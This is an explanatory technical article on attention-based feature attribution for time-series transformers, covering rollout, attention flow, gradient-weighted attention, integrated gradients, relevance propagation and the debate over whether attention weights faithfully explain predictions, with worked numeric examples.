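# Attention-based feature attribution for time-series transformers

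## What does an attention-based explanation of a time-series model claim?

A transformer is a neural network that splits its input into tokens, represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and passes information between the vectors through an operation called attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and researchers have since adapted it to time series, which are measurements ordered in time, such as hourly electricity demand or a patient's heart rate. For every pair of tokens, attention computes a weight that sets how much of one token's content goes into the other's vector. Each token's incoming weights sum to one, so they look like percentages, which makes it easy to read a plot of them as showing what mattered to the prediction.

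In a typical example, *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) describes a model, the TFT, trained on the hourly electricity consumption of 370 customers. The model uses the past week (168 hours) to forecast the next 24 hours. Its attention weights over the past week spiked at daily intervals, so a heat map of them would show a pale strip with a dark band every 24 hours. Lim and colleagues interpret such weights as indicating "the most important past time steps" behind the model's decisions.

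Other papers read their plots the same way. *A transformer-based deep q learning approach for dynamic load balancing* (2025), which used the TFT to predict network traffic, takes a higher weight to mean that the model puts more emphasis on that time step. *TgDLF2.0* (2022), on electrical load, presents attention matrices as showing what the transformer has learned. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a heat map as a claim that some parts of the input were more relevant to the model's decision than others, so a heat map can be tested and can be wrong.

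### The table and its scores

The model's input is a table with T rows, one per time step, and D columns, one per variable. In the electricity case, T is 168 and D is four (consumption, hour of day, day of week and a running time index), so the table has 672 cells. Consumption is the series to be predicted, and the other three variables are covariates, which are inputs the model doesn't predict. The past period is called the lookback window, and the future period to be forecast is called the horizon. The output is a forecast over the horizon or, for classification, a score for each class, such as "normal" and "abnormal" for a heart trace.

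An attribution is a set of scores for how much each part of that table mattered to a given prediction. The scores can belong to cells (consumption at 6 pm on Tuesday), rows (everything recorded at 6 pm on Tuesday) or columns (consumption over the whole week). In *What went wrong and when?*, Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) argue for scoring cells, because a clinician needs to know both which measurement moved a prediction and when. The TFT heat map scores only rows. Lim and colleagues say that ordinary attention over time steps cannot tell apart the variables at one step, and they take their variable scores from a separate part of the network, which assigns each variable a selection weight. Among the past inputs in the electricity data, the hour of day got a median weight of 0.46 and consumption got 0.36.

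Attention is one of several sources of attributions. In *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023) survey the alternatives, such as taking the derivative of the output with respect to each input. They class attention-based models as "inherently interpretable" because the explanation comes from the model's own computation and doesn't require a separate method afterwards.

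### One transformer layer, step by step

What a token holds depends on the model. A point token holds one time step, and *EMAformer* (2025) describes many earlier forecasters as putting all the variables at that step into one token. A patch token holds a short run of steps, usually of one variable. A variate token holds one variable's whole lookback window, so the attention matrix relates variables to each other, as in *Mask2Cause* (2026), and has no rows for individual time steps.

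*A Time Series Is Worth 64 Words* (Nie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) introduces PatchTST, a forecaster that is a convenient example because it stays close to the original transformer. One version takes 336 past steps of a single variable and cuts them into 42 overlapping patches of 16 steps. A learned matrix converts the 16 numbers in each patch into a vector, the embedding. The model adds a learned position vector to each embedding because attention by itself ignores order.

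Three more learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve only to compute the weights; the value is the content that moves. Stack the queries as the rows of a matrix Q, do the same for the keys (K) and the values (V), and write d_k for the length of a key. Then

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k), and the output is AV.

The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. Dividing by √d_k keeps those products from growing with the dimension of the vectors. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each entry and divides by the row's total, so the entries in each row are non-negative and sum to one. Row *i* of A therefore holds the weights applied to the values of all tokens, including token *i*, when computing the output for token *i*. For PatchTST's 42 patches, A has 42 rows and 42 columns.

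In a small invented example, three patch tokens hold Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. The keys have length four, so √d_k is 2. Wednesday's row uses the query (1, 1, 1, 1) and the three keys (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 1, −1). Each value is a single number to keep the arithmetic short.

| Token | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
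| Monday | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 3 | 0.73 |
| Wednesday | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | −1 | −0.09 |

The attention output for Wednesday is 0.71. Nearly all of it comes from Tuesday because Monday's value is close to zero, but a heat map of Wednesday's attention weights would show Monday darkest by far.

The rest of the layer adds further complications. Several attention heads run in parallel, each with its own three matrices and so its own A, and another matrix combines their outputs. A residual connection then adds the token's incoming vector to the attention output. In the example, if Wednesday's incoming value is 2, the result is 2.71, and most of that is Wednesday's own content, although Wednesday had the smallest weight in the row. After that, the feed-forward network (FFN) transforms each token separately, with its own residual connection.

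Models usually stack several such layers. From the second layer on, a weight on "Monday" is a weight on a vector that also contains some of Tuesday and Wednesday. Methods such as attention rollout are meant to trace this mixing back to the input. PatchTST then joins all the token vectors into one long vector, which a linear output layer maps to the forecast, so no single row of A corresponds to the forecast. The TFT has a row for each future hour, so Lim and colleagues could plot one.

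### Routing, dependence and cause

A reader can interpret the dark band at 24 hours in at least three ways, each requiring more evidence than the one before.

The most modest claim is about routing: attention carried information from that position to the forecast hour, in proportion to the shade. For one head in one layer, the weights are sufficient evidence for this, since they are the shares the model used in its arithmetic. But a position doesn't correspond exactly to an hour. The TFT runs a recurrent network over the series before attention, so the vector at "Tuesday, 6 pm" already contains information from the hours before it. A residual path also lets information skip the attention block. And where heads carry different values, as they do in the standard design, Lim and colleagues concede that the weights alone do not indicate importance. They made the TFT's heads share one set of values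 so that an average of the weights would be meaningful. *Graph Neural Networks for Electricity Load Forecasting* (2025) makes only the routing claim, using attention weights between places on a network as a proxy for the flow of information and not as definitive signs of causal influence.

Most readers also want to know what the prediction depends on. They want to know whether changing consumption 24 hours ago would have changed the forecast, and whether it would have done so more than changing consumption in one of the pale hours. The weights don't show this, as the Monday and Tuesday example illustrates, so finding out requires changing the input and running the model again.

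*GraphToolbox* (2026) reports both quantities for a graph attention network, a relative of the transformer in which each node takes in information only from its neighbours. The network forecasts electricity load for the 12 regions of France, with each region as a node. Alongside each attention weight, the paper measured an occlusion influence, which is how far a region's forecast moves when the yearly mean replaces a neighbour's inputs. Over 24 links between regions, the two had a rank correlation of 0.69, with 0.26 in winter and 0.81 in summer. So the weights did carry information about dependence, on average and in that model. But they ranked only the neighbours, whose inputs each moved the forecast by 27 to 146 megawatts, whereas the region's own data moved it by 662. Stable attention rankings also didn't guarantee stable dependence. When the model was retrained, the attention rankings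 hardly changed (correlations of 0.93 to 0.97 between runs), while the influence rankings sometimes changed almost completely (0.03 to 0.89).

The most ambitious reading is a causal claim about the world, that whatever happened 24 hours ago drives demand now. Tests on the model cannot establish this, because the model learned from correlations in past records and will use any input that helps it predict. The hour of day ranked above consumption in the TFT's selection weights, but the hour does not itself cause demand. It stands in for habits, working hours and daylight.

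*GraphToolbox* gives a clearer example with a second model, which forecasts French net load (demand minus solar and wind generation). The model's prediction is by construction a sum of one contribution per group of inputs, so each contribution can be read directly. Over the test year, the contributions of past net load had a standard deviation of 6.7 gigawatts, those of temperature 3.4 and those of wind 2.6. The effect of any one wind value in one region had a standard deviation below 14 megawatts, so scores for single cells would have made wind look negligible. *GraphToolbox* notes that even these attributions "remain associational". The additive form shows how each group of inputs enters the prediction, but not whether those inputs cause changes in net load. Establishing that requires information from outside the model, either an experiment on the process itself or explicit assumptions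 about which variables can affect which.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Most of the argument over attention concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model's prediction depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg, writing about language models, insist on separating faithfulness from plausibility, the degree to which an attribution convinces a reader, because an explanation can have either without the other. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A convincing explanation that misdescribes the model may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on it.

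Attention plots for electricity data easily look plausible, because demand repeats daily and experts expect a dark band every 24 hours. Readers knew about this daily rhythm before seeing the model, so a plot that matches it is weak evidence that this forecast used those hours. Lim and colleagues expect their plots to build trust with experts through sanity checks. This is reasonable, since a spike every 17 hours would be worth investigating, but the checks only test whether the plots are plausible.

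In *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak*, Akamatsu and Yamanaka (2026) show that the hour a model attends to most can be a poor guide to where its forecast peaks, even when the attention map looks good and invites that reading. In their model, a summary of the past week's demand attends to 24 tokens, one for each hour of the coming day, which hold weather and calendar data. On 31 test days from Panama, the forecast peak missed the true peak by a median of 0 hours, while the most-attended hour missed it by a median of 5 and never matched it. Attention within an hour of the forecast's own peak was only 1.11 times what an even spread would give.

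Yet the attention profile looked plausible. It was smooth and followed a broadly daily shape, and a typical day's profile correlated at 0.83 with the average one. It also responded to the inputs, since replacing the weather with its training average made it nearly flat. Across three training runs, however, the most-attended hour missed the actual peak by a median of 1 to 6 hours, and in every run the model's forecast of the peak hour was closer on most days. These results come from one dataset and one unusual architecture. They show that the most-attended hour was not a reliable guide to the hour of the peak, but not that the model ignored its attention, because weather at noon may well shape a peak at three.

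Jacovi and Goldberg argue against measuring faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right, because a person who could judge its faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They make no exception for "inherently interpretable" models, including those that use attention, and treat that label as a claim to verify. A common test is erasure, which removes the inputs with the highest scores and checks whether the prediction changes. This is still a proxy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test rests on assumptions, and verdicts can differ between tasks and models. For heat maps, one such assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg state without endorsing, is that the parts of the input contribute independently of each other.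 This assumption fits consecutive hours of demand poorly, because if the 6 pm reading is deleted, most of its information can still be inferred from the readings at 5 and 7. Tonekaboni and colleagues met the same difficulty in their own tests and carried the previous measurement forward instead of deleting a value.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An attribution reduces a large computation to a few hundred scores and must lose information, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it misleads. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of the inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

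## How are attention weights turned into scores for the inputs?

A transformer with three layers and eight heads computes 24 attention matrices for every input, but an attribution assigns a single score to each token. Several procedures convert the matrices into these scores. They differ in how many layers they cover, whether they use anything besides attention, and whether the scores depend on the output being explained. Researchers developed nearly all of them on text and images.

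A small invented model is enough to make them disagree. It has two attention layers and three tokens, and its prediction comes from token 3. These are the first layer's weights:

| First layer | on token 1 | on token 2 | on token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row of token 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Row of token 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Row of token 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

In the second layer only token 3's row matters, and it is [0.5, 0.1, 0.4].

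### One layer's weights

The simplest procedure takes the last layer, averages its matrices over the heads, and reads the row of the token that produces the prediction. With H heads, and *i* for the token to be explained, the score of token *j* is

score(j) = (1/H) Σₕ Aᵢⱼ⁽ʰ⁾

In the example, token 1 ranks first with an average weight of 0.5 across heads. That average could come from two heads that both give it 0.5, or from one that gives it 0.9 and another that gives it 0.1. For PatchTST, the user also has to average over the rows of the attention matrix, because no single row corresponds to the forecast.

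The calculation takes almost no extra compute because the model has already computed the weights. But it leaves out the values, the residual connections, the feed-forward network and all the earlier layers. The earlier layers matter here because 0.6 of token 1's first-layer attention weight is on token 2.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, compared attention weights with the effect of masking each word in a six-layer language model. The model read the start of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", and predicted whether the verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" marker and recorded how much the predicted probability of the right answer changed. Over 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation between attention weights and these changes was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.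 Above the third layer the weights were nearly uniform, so they barely distinguished one word from another.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed rollout to trace the last layer's weights back to the input. Because of the residual connection, a layer's output is roughly its input plus the attention-weighted input, which makes the layer's effective matrix A + I, where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). Halving that makes each row sum to one again. Rollout then works in three steps:

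1. Average each layer's attention over its heads.
2. Replace each averaged matrix A with Ã = 0.5A + 0.5I.
3. Multiply the matrices from the last layer L down to the first: R = Ã⁽ᴸ⁾ ⋯ Ã⁽²⁾Ã⁽¹⁾.

Row *i* of R holds the scores for token *i*. In the example, token 3's last-layer row becomes [0.25, 0.05, 0.7], and the rows of the first layer become [0.6, 0.3, 0.1], [0.05, 0.9, 0.05] and [0.15, 0.15, 0.7]. The score of input 1 is the sum over all routes from input 1 to token 3. The route through token 1 gives 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, the route through token 2 gives 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the route through token 3 gives 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105, for a total of 0.2575. The scores for all three inputs are [0.2575, 0.225, 0.5175], so the top token changes from 1 to 3.

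This ranking depends on the residual allowance. Multiplying the two attention matrices without it gives [0.23, 0.50, 0.27], which puts token 2 first. The allowance of one half is a convention, not a measured value. In the earlier example with Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, the residual path supplied 2 of the final 2.71, or about three quarters. Rollout also ignores the values, normalisation and the FFN.

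On the verb task, rollout's last-layer scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the effect of removing a word, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. This is a large gain, but the model was small and trained for a single task. Abnar and Zuidema also tested DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, on the sentiment of film reviews. There they compared the scores with input gradients (how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word's vector), and both correlations were weak, at 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

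They also warn that when a model stops each token from attending to later ones, as many forecasting models do, rollout favours the earliest tokens unless the user first corrects for how many tokens each position can attend to. The method still spread quickly. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) reports that the paper introducing the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches much as PatchTST cuts a series, already used rollout for its attention maps.

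### What depth does to rollout

In *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements. Each measurement had its own token, and there was no time dimension. The models explained about 69% of the variance at every depth, but the rollout matrices changed greatly as more layers' matrices were multiplied together.

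To measure the change, they used the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows:

κ(R) = ½ maxᵢ,ₖ Σⱼ |Rᵢⱼ − Rₖⱼ|

This measure is 1 when two rows have no overlap and 0 when all rows are the same. For rollout matrices averaged over the test set, it was 0.17 with 3 layers, 0.0008 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20. With 20 layers, every token had practically the same row, so rollout gave practically the same scores whichever token the user wanted explained.

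Much of this follows from the formula. The identity makes up half of each matrix, so if all the tokens in a layer attended in exactly the same way, the coefficient would halve with every layer. It would be 0.125 after 3 layers and 0.00000095 after 20, not far below the measured values. A forecaster with one row per future hour could have the same problem. If its rollout maps for 3 am and 6 pm look alike, the cause may be repeated multiplication rather than both forecasts relying on the same history. The effect should be much milder in a model with two or three layers.

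When the rows become alike, the row they share can still put more weight on some inputs than on others, and in the trained models it did. Its total distance from an even spread was between 0.13 and 0.16 at every depth, so an input's score differed from an equal share by about 15% on average. In untrained models with random parameters, the average difference was about 2%. Rollout in a deep model can therefore still rank the inputs, but it gives one ranking for the whole model instead of one for each token.

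It is doubtful that this ranking reflects the predictions. Biccari and colleagues compared it with scores from GradientExplainer, a tool that estimates each input's contribution from gradients. The two methods shared on average 50% to 78% of their top six variables, depending on depth, but their rank correlation over all 72 variables was close to zero. They present rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, and explicitly not as a faithful attribution.

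### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed a second method that treats the same adjusted weights as the capacities of pipes. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so its strength is the minimum of its weights instead of their product. An input's score is the maximum flow, which is the most that can pass between it and the explained token over all routes together without exceeding any pipe's capacity.

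In the example, the routes between token 3 and input 1 can carry 0.25, 0.05 and 0.15, for a total of 0.45. Input 2 also gets 0.45, and input 3 gets 0.85. Inputs 1 and 2, which rollout scored slightly differently, are now tied. This fits Abnar and Zuidema's observation that flow spreads its scores over a group of tokens while rollout is more focused. The scores add up to 1.75 because the method computes each one separately, as if the other inputs were not using any of the capacity.

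A serious drawback of flow is the amount of computation it needs. For *d* layers and *n* tokens, Abnar and Zuidema say computation grows as d·n² for rollout and d²·n⁴ for flow. With three layers, these expressions come to about 5,300 for rollout and 28 million for flow with 42 patch tokens, and about 85,000 and 7.2 billion with a week of 168 hourly tokens. These figures aren't running times, but they explain why later papers sometimes left flow out of their comparisons. Flow also improved little on rollout. On the verb task, its last-layer correlation with the effect of removing words was 0.70, practically the same as rollout's, although its correlation with input gradients was higher (0.61 against 0.54). Like rollout, flow omits the values and the FFN.

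Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, identified another problem. When the flow goes to all inputs at once, many different flows can reach the same maximum, so the scores depend on which one the software finds. In the example, token 3 can exchange a total of 1.0 with the three inputs, but input 1's share can be anything from 0 to 0.45. Their method adds a log barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as the flow in a pipe approaches the pipe's capacity, so that only one solution remains. They prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a joint payoff fairly among players. The proof covers how flow is divided in the graph, so it applies to the prediction only as far as the graph represents the model.

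Generalized Attention Flow also lets the user choose the capacities, which can be the attention weights, the positive part of their gradients, or the positive part of the weights multiplied by their gradients. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht tested these on text classification, where one variant beat the existing methods in most settings.

### Weighting attention by gradients

Attention weights are never negative, so neither rollout nor flow can distinguish an input that raised the output from one that lowered it. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) criticize rollout for this in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, and add that its scores are the same for every class. For a heart trace, rollout would give the same map to explain both "normal" and "abnormal".

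Their remedy uses gradients. The gradient of an output *y* with respect to an attention weight is the rate at which *y* would change if that weight rose slightly. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, give the simpler of their two versions:

1. Choose one output *y* and compute ∂y/∂A for every attention matrix.
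2. Multiply each weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads: Ā = meanₕ[(∂y/∂A ⊙ A)⁺], where ⊙ multiplies matching entries.
3. Start with R = I and, going up through the layers, update R ← R + ĀR.

To apply this to the example, we treat each token as a single number, hold the attention weights fixed, and leave out the FFN and normalisation. Suppose the tokens hold −0.2, 1.0 and 0.5 after the first layer. The output is token 3 after the second layer. The residual path contributes 0.5 and attention contributes 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, for a total of 0.7. The gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight is the value that weight multiplies, so the gradients are [−0.2, 1.0, 0.5].

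Multiplying by the weights gives [−0.1, 0.1, 0.2], and keeping only the positive products gives [0, 0.1, 0.2]. Token 1 drops out because its product is negative, even though it had the largest weight in the row. The values above imply inputs to the first layer of about −0.506, 0.565 and 0.345. Applying the same steps to that layer gives final scores of 0, 0.39 and 1.43. The last score includes token 3's starting value of 1.

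The method needs one forward and one backward pass through the model. Removing the negative products stops them from accumulating as if they were support. In the example's last layer, this leaves only token 1 with a score. The removal also discards information. In classification, this loss is partly offset because evidence against "abnormal" tends to appear as evidence for "normal". A forecast has no opposing class, so the user has to run the method again with the sign of the output reversed to find the inputs that pulled the forecast down.

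In the 2020 version, Chefer and colleagues multiplied the gradients by relevance scores instead of attention weights. They tested it on ImageNet photographs and on a text benchmark in which people had marked the passages that justified a decision. Some of the image tests removed pixels and measured the effect on the model, which gives evidence about faithfulness. The other image tests measured plausibility by checking whether the map covered the object, and the text benchmark did so by checking agreement with the human marks. In the 2021 paper, they applied the simpler version to models that combine images with text and to an object detector. They also gave rules for models in which one set of tokens attends to another, such as an object detector with one decoder token per object, each attending to regions of the image. An encoder-decoder forecaster has a similar structure, with future steps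 that attend to past ones.

### Integrated gradients on the attention matrix

A gradient describes only a small change around the current weights. If the output has levelled off, the gradient can be near zero for a weight that did a lot to get it there. Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a reference point to the actual values. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) applied the idea to attention by scaling a head's matrix A up from zero:

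Attr(A) = A ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂A dα

Here F is the chosen output and α runs from 0 (no attention) to 1 (the actual weights). In practice, a sum over discrete steps replaces the integral, so 20 steps require 20 forward and backward passes for each head.

The scores satisfy completeness, which means they add up to the difference between the actual output and the output at the reference point. Our example is linear in the last layer's weights, so the gradient is constant along the path and the scores are [−0.1, 0.1, 0.2]. They sum to 0.2, which is the change in output from 0.5 without attention to 0.7 with it.

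Now suppose the output layer passes on only the part of the result above 0.6. The output is then 0.1 with attention and 0 without it. Weight times gradient still gives [−0.1, 0.1, 0.2], whose sum is twice the real change. The output doesn't change over the first half of the path, so integrated gradients give [−0.05, 0.05, 0.1], which sums to the correct 0.1.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that scores of this kind have meaning only relative to the chosen reference. Ouyang, Chen and Epps (2026) point out in *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* that with zero attention as the reference, the other heads and the residual connections stay active, so the reference output isn't neutral. This makes zero attention an awkward choice.

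The formula also scores links between tokens within a layer, not the inputs themselves. In the second layer, the 0.1 for token 2 belongs to a vector that already mixes all three inputs. *Self-Attention Attribution* used the link scores to draw trees of interactions between tokens and to decide which heads to remove from language models. Ouyang and colleagues say the scores were a better guide than the raw weights to which heads mattered. They applied the formula to events extracted from wearable sensors, such as blinks and head movements, in a model with a single attention layer, so the scored links led directly to the input events.

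### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output and works backwards. The value of the output is the total relevance. Each layer passes all of the relevance it receives to the layer below, and each unit gets a share in proportion to what it contributed. For a layer with inputs xᵢ and outputs yⱼ, the conservation rule is

Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ R(yⱼ)

If the rule holds in every layer, the scores of the inputs add up to the output.

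A simple way to score the inputs is to multiply each one by its gradient. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) shows that this method does not conserve relevance in two parts of a transformer. One is layer normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard spread. Doubling a vector before this step leaves the result practically unchanged, so the gradient in that direction is almost zero and nearly all the relevance is lost. The other is the attention head, which uses its inputs both as the content it passes on and in the softmax that sets the attention weights. The second use adds or removes relevance.

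Ali and colleagues treat both the attention weights and the rescaling factor as constants while computing the explanation. An attention head then becomes an ordinary weighted sum. With pᵢⱼ for the weight of token *i* in the output for token *j*, relevance follows the contributions:

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ [xᵢpᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖpₖⱼ] R(yⱼ)

This rule does not need a separate implementation. Once a software command marks the attention weights and scaling factors as constants, multiplying the input by the gradient gives the right result. This takes no more computation than ordinary gradient times input.

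In the example, the total relevance is the output, 0.7. Propagating it back through the second layer gives −0.1 to token 1, 0.1 to token 2, and 0.7 to token 3 (0.2 through attention and 0.5 through the residual path). Propagating these values back through the first layer gives input scores of −0.52, 0.51 and 0.71, which sum to 0.70. Input 1, which gradient-weighted attention scored as zero, lowered the output by about as much as input 2 raised it. As a check, setting input 1 to zero while keeping the attention weights fixed raises the output from 0.70 to 1.22.

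Each of these scores equals the rollout score multiplied by the value of the input and by four, which undoes the two halvings. For instance, 4 × 0.2575 × (−0.506) = −0.52. In this very simple model, rollout would therefore give the correct relative contributions if all the inputs had the same value. The relation does not hold in real models, which also have value matrices, normalisation and FFNs.

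Chefer and colleagues showed in their 2020 paper that residual connections can make individual scores very large even when relevance is conserved. If the residual path contributes 101 and attention contributes −100, the sum is 1, and the rule assigns relevances of 101 and −100. These scores add up to the correct total, but they are sensitive to small changes. Chefer and colleagues' version of the rule adds a normalisation step to limit this problem.

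Treating the attention weights as constants also ignores why the model attended where it did. Suppose a holiday flag directs a forecasting model's attention to the previous holiday but adds no content of its own. The rule would credit the previous holiday's demand and give the flag nothing. AttnLRP, a later method, also sends relevance through the queries and keys. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) describe it as the best available method for transformers, requiring about as much computation as one backward pass. They also found a gap in how it handles position. Many models add a position vector to each token, and part of the relevance belongs to that vector. If the user counts only the relevance of the content, the scores no longer add up to the output. Their version gives position a separate score.

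Ali and colleagues tested their rules on film reviews, tweets, dialogue, handwritten digits cut into image regions, and 1,522 chemical compounds. When they removed or added inputs in order of relevance, their rules beat the alternatives on most tasks. Bakish and colleagues tested on text and images. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies a form of AttnLRP to a trained time-series forecaster, one scalar prediction at a time, and averages the size of each input's relevance over many samples.

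### Sign, chosen output and the feed-forward network

The table lists what each procedure gives for the three tokens of the example, and what it takes into account in a full model.

| Procedure | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Signed scores | Depends on chosen output | Accounts for the FFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer's weights | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | No | No | No |
| Rollout | 0.2575 | 0.225 | 0.5175 | No | No | No |
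| Attention flow | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.85 | No | No | No |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0 | 0.39 | 1.43 | No, drops negatives | Yes | Only through gradients |
| Integrated gradients (last layer) | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Yes | Yes | Only through gradients |
| Relevance propagation | −0.52 | 0.51 | 0.71 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the rules cover it |

This kind of disagreement is common in real models too. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

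The dependence on a chosen output means that the user of a forecaster has to pick a number to explain. A 24-hour forecast contains 24 numbers, and each can have its own attribution. The user could explain the day's total instead, but under Ali and colleagues' rules, the relevance for a sum is the sum of the separate relevances, so an input that raises the noon forecast and lowers the evening forecast by the same amount scores zero. The first three procedures in the table avoid this choice only because they don't use the output. Where a model has one row per future hour, the user can choose a row, but that selects a token and still doesn't show whether the forecast rose or fell.

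The FFN is harder to deal with. It can't move information between tokens, but it can amplify, suppress or reverse what attention brought in. Gradient-weighted attention and integrated gradients reflect the effect of every FFN between an attention layer and the output, because the gradient passes back through them, but neither method divides credit inside an FFN. In gradient-weighted attention, the multiplication that traces scores back to the inputs uses only attention matrices.

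Relevance propagation can go through the FFN, but some implementations don't handle this step properly. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations following Ali and colleagues had special rules only for the attention block and didn't redistribute relevance through the FFN's nonlinear activation function. The usual remedy is an identity rule, which passes a unit's relevance through the activation unchanged. Plain gradient times input gives the same result if the activation is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With GELU, a smoother activation common in transformers, the results differ, and the scores from gradient times input no longer add up to the prediction.

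## What changes when the tokens are measurements instead of words?

The dispute over whether attention weights explain a prediction began in language research in 2019. The models in its central experiments were simpler than transformers. Most used a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word and updates a hidden state, a vector that summarises the words so far. A single attention layer gave each hidden state a weight, and the weighted average went to the output layer. Each prediction therefore had only one attention weight per word, and there was no need to trace attention through several layers.

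### The dispute in language research

Jain and Wallace (2019) argue in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction.

They ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient, and by leave-one-out importance, which is the change in the output when one word is deleted. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention had an average correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. On posts about hockey and baseball, the averages were between 0.05 and 0.14. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

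When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a layer that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. They suspected that recurrence caused the poor agreement, because a hidden state can contain information from every word, while the heat map shows its weight on only one.

For the other condition, they kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping a classifier's output within 0.01 of its original value. In one negative review, the original weights favoured the word "waste" and an alternative set favoured "was", but the output was still 0.01. They found many such cases in every dataset except the hospital notes of patients with diabetes,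 where moving the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few telling words settle the diagnosis.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked the narrower question of whether attention weights correctly rank the hidden states by importance, whatever those states contain. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. In recurrent models that attend to whole sentences, zeroing the highest weight changed the class more often than zeroing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither changed it.

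They then removed items in ranked order until the predicted class changed. In every model that mixed context into the words before attention, the gradient order needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In models without that mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's suspicion about recurrence.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace had inserted weights by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any model would produce them. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) makes the same objection. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a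 second explanation doesn't make the first one false. A yes-or-no classifier condenses the 179 words of an average film review into one number, so many weightings unsurprisingly give the same result.

They therefore trained whole models as adversaries, rewarding them for matching the original model's outputs and for using different attention weights. On film reviews, one adversary's weights differed from the originals by 0.615, out of a maximum of about 0.69. Its F1 score, which measures classification accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. So a trained model can reach very different weights, although matching the outputs was harder than it had seemed from the tests with hand-inserted weights.

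Wiegreffe and Pinter next asked whether the two sets of weights were equally useful. They trained a simple network that processes each word without context and combines the results using weights supplied from outside. Its F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
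| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were better than equal ones in every case, and the adversary's were much worse except on anaemia. The original weights therefore highlighted words that are informative for the task. This is weaker than faithfulness, since a word can be informative even if the recurrent model didn't rely on it for that prediction. The adversary classified as well as the original, and a user who had only the adversary would have seen only its heat map.

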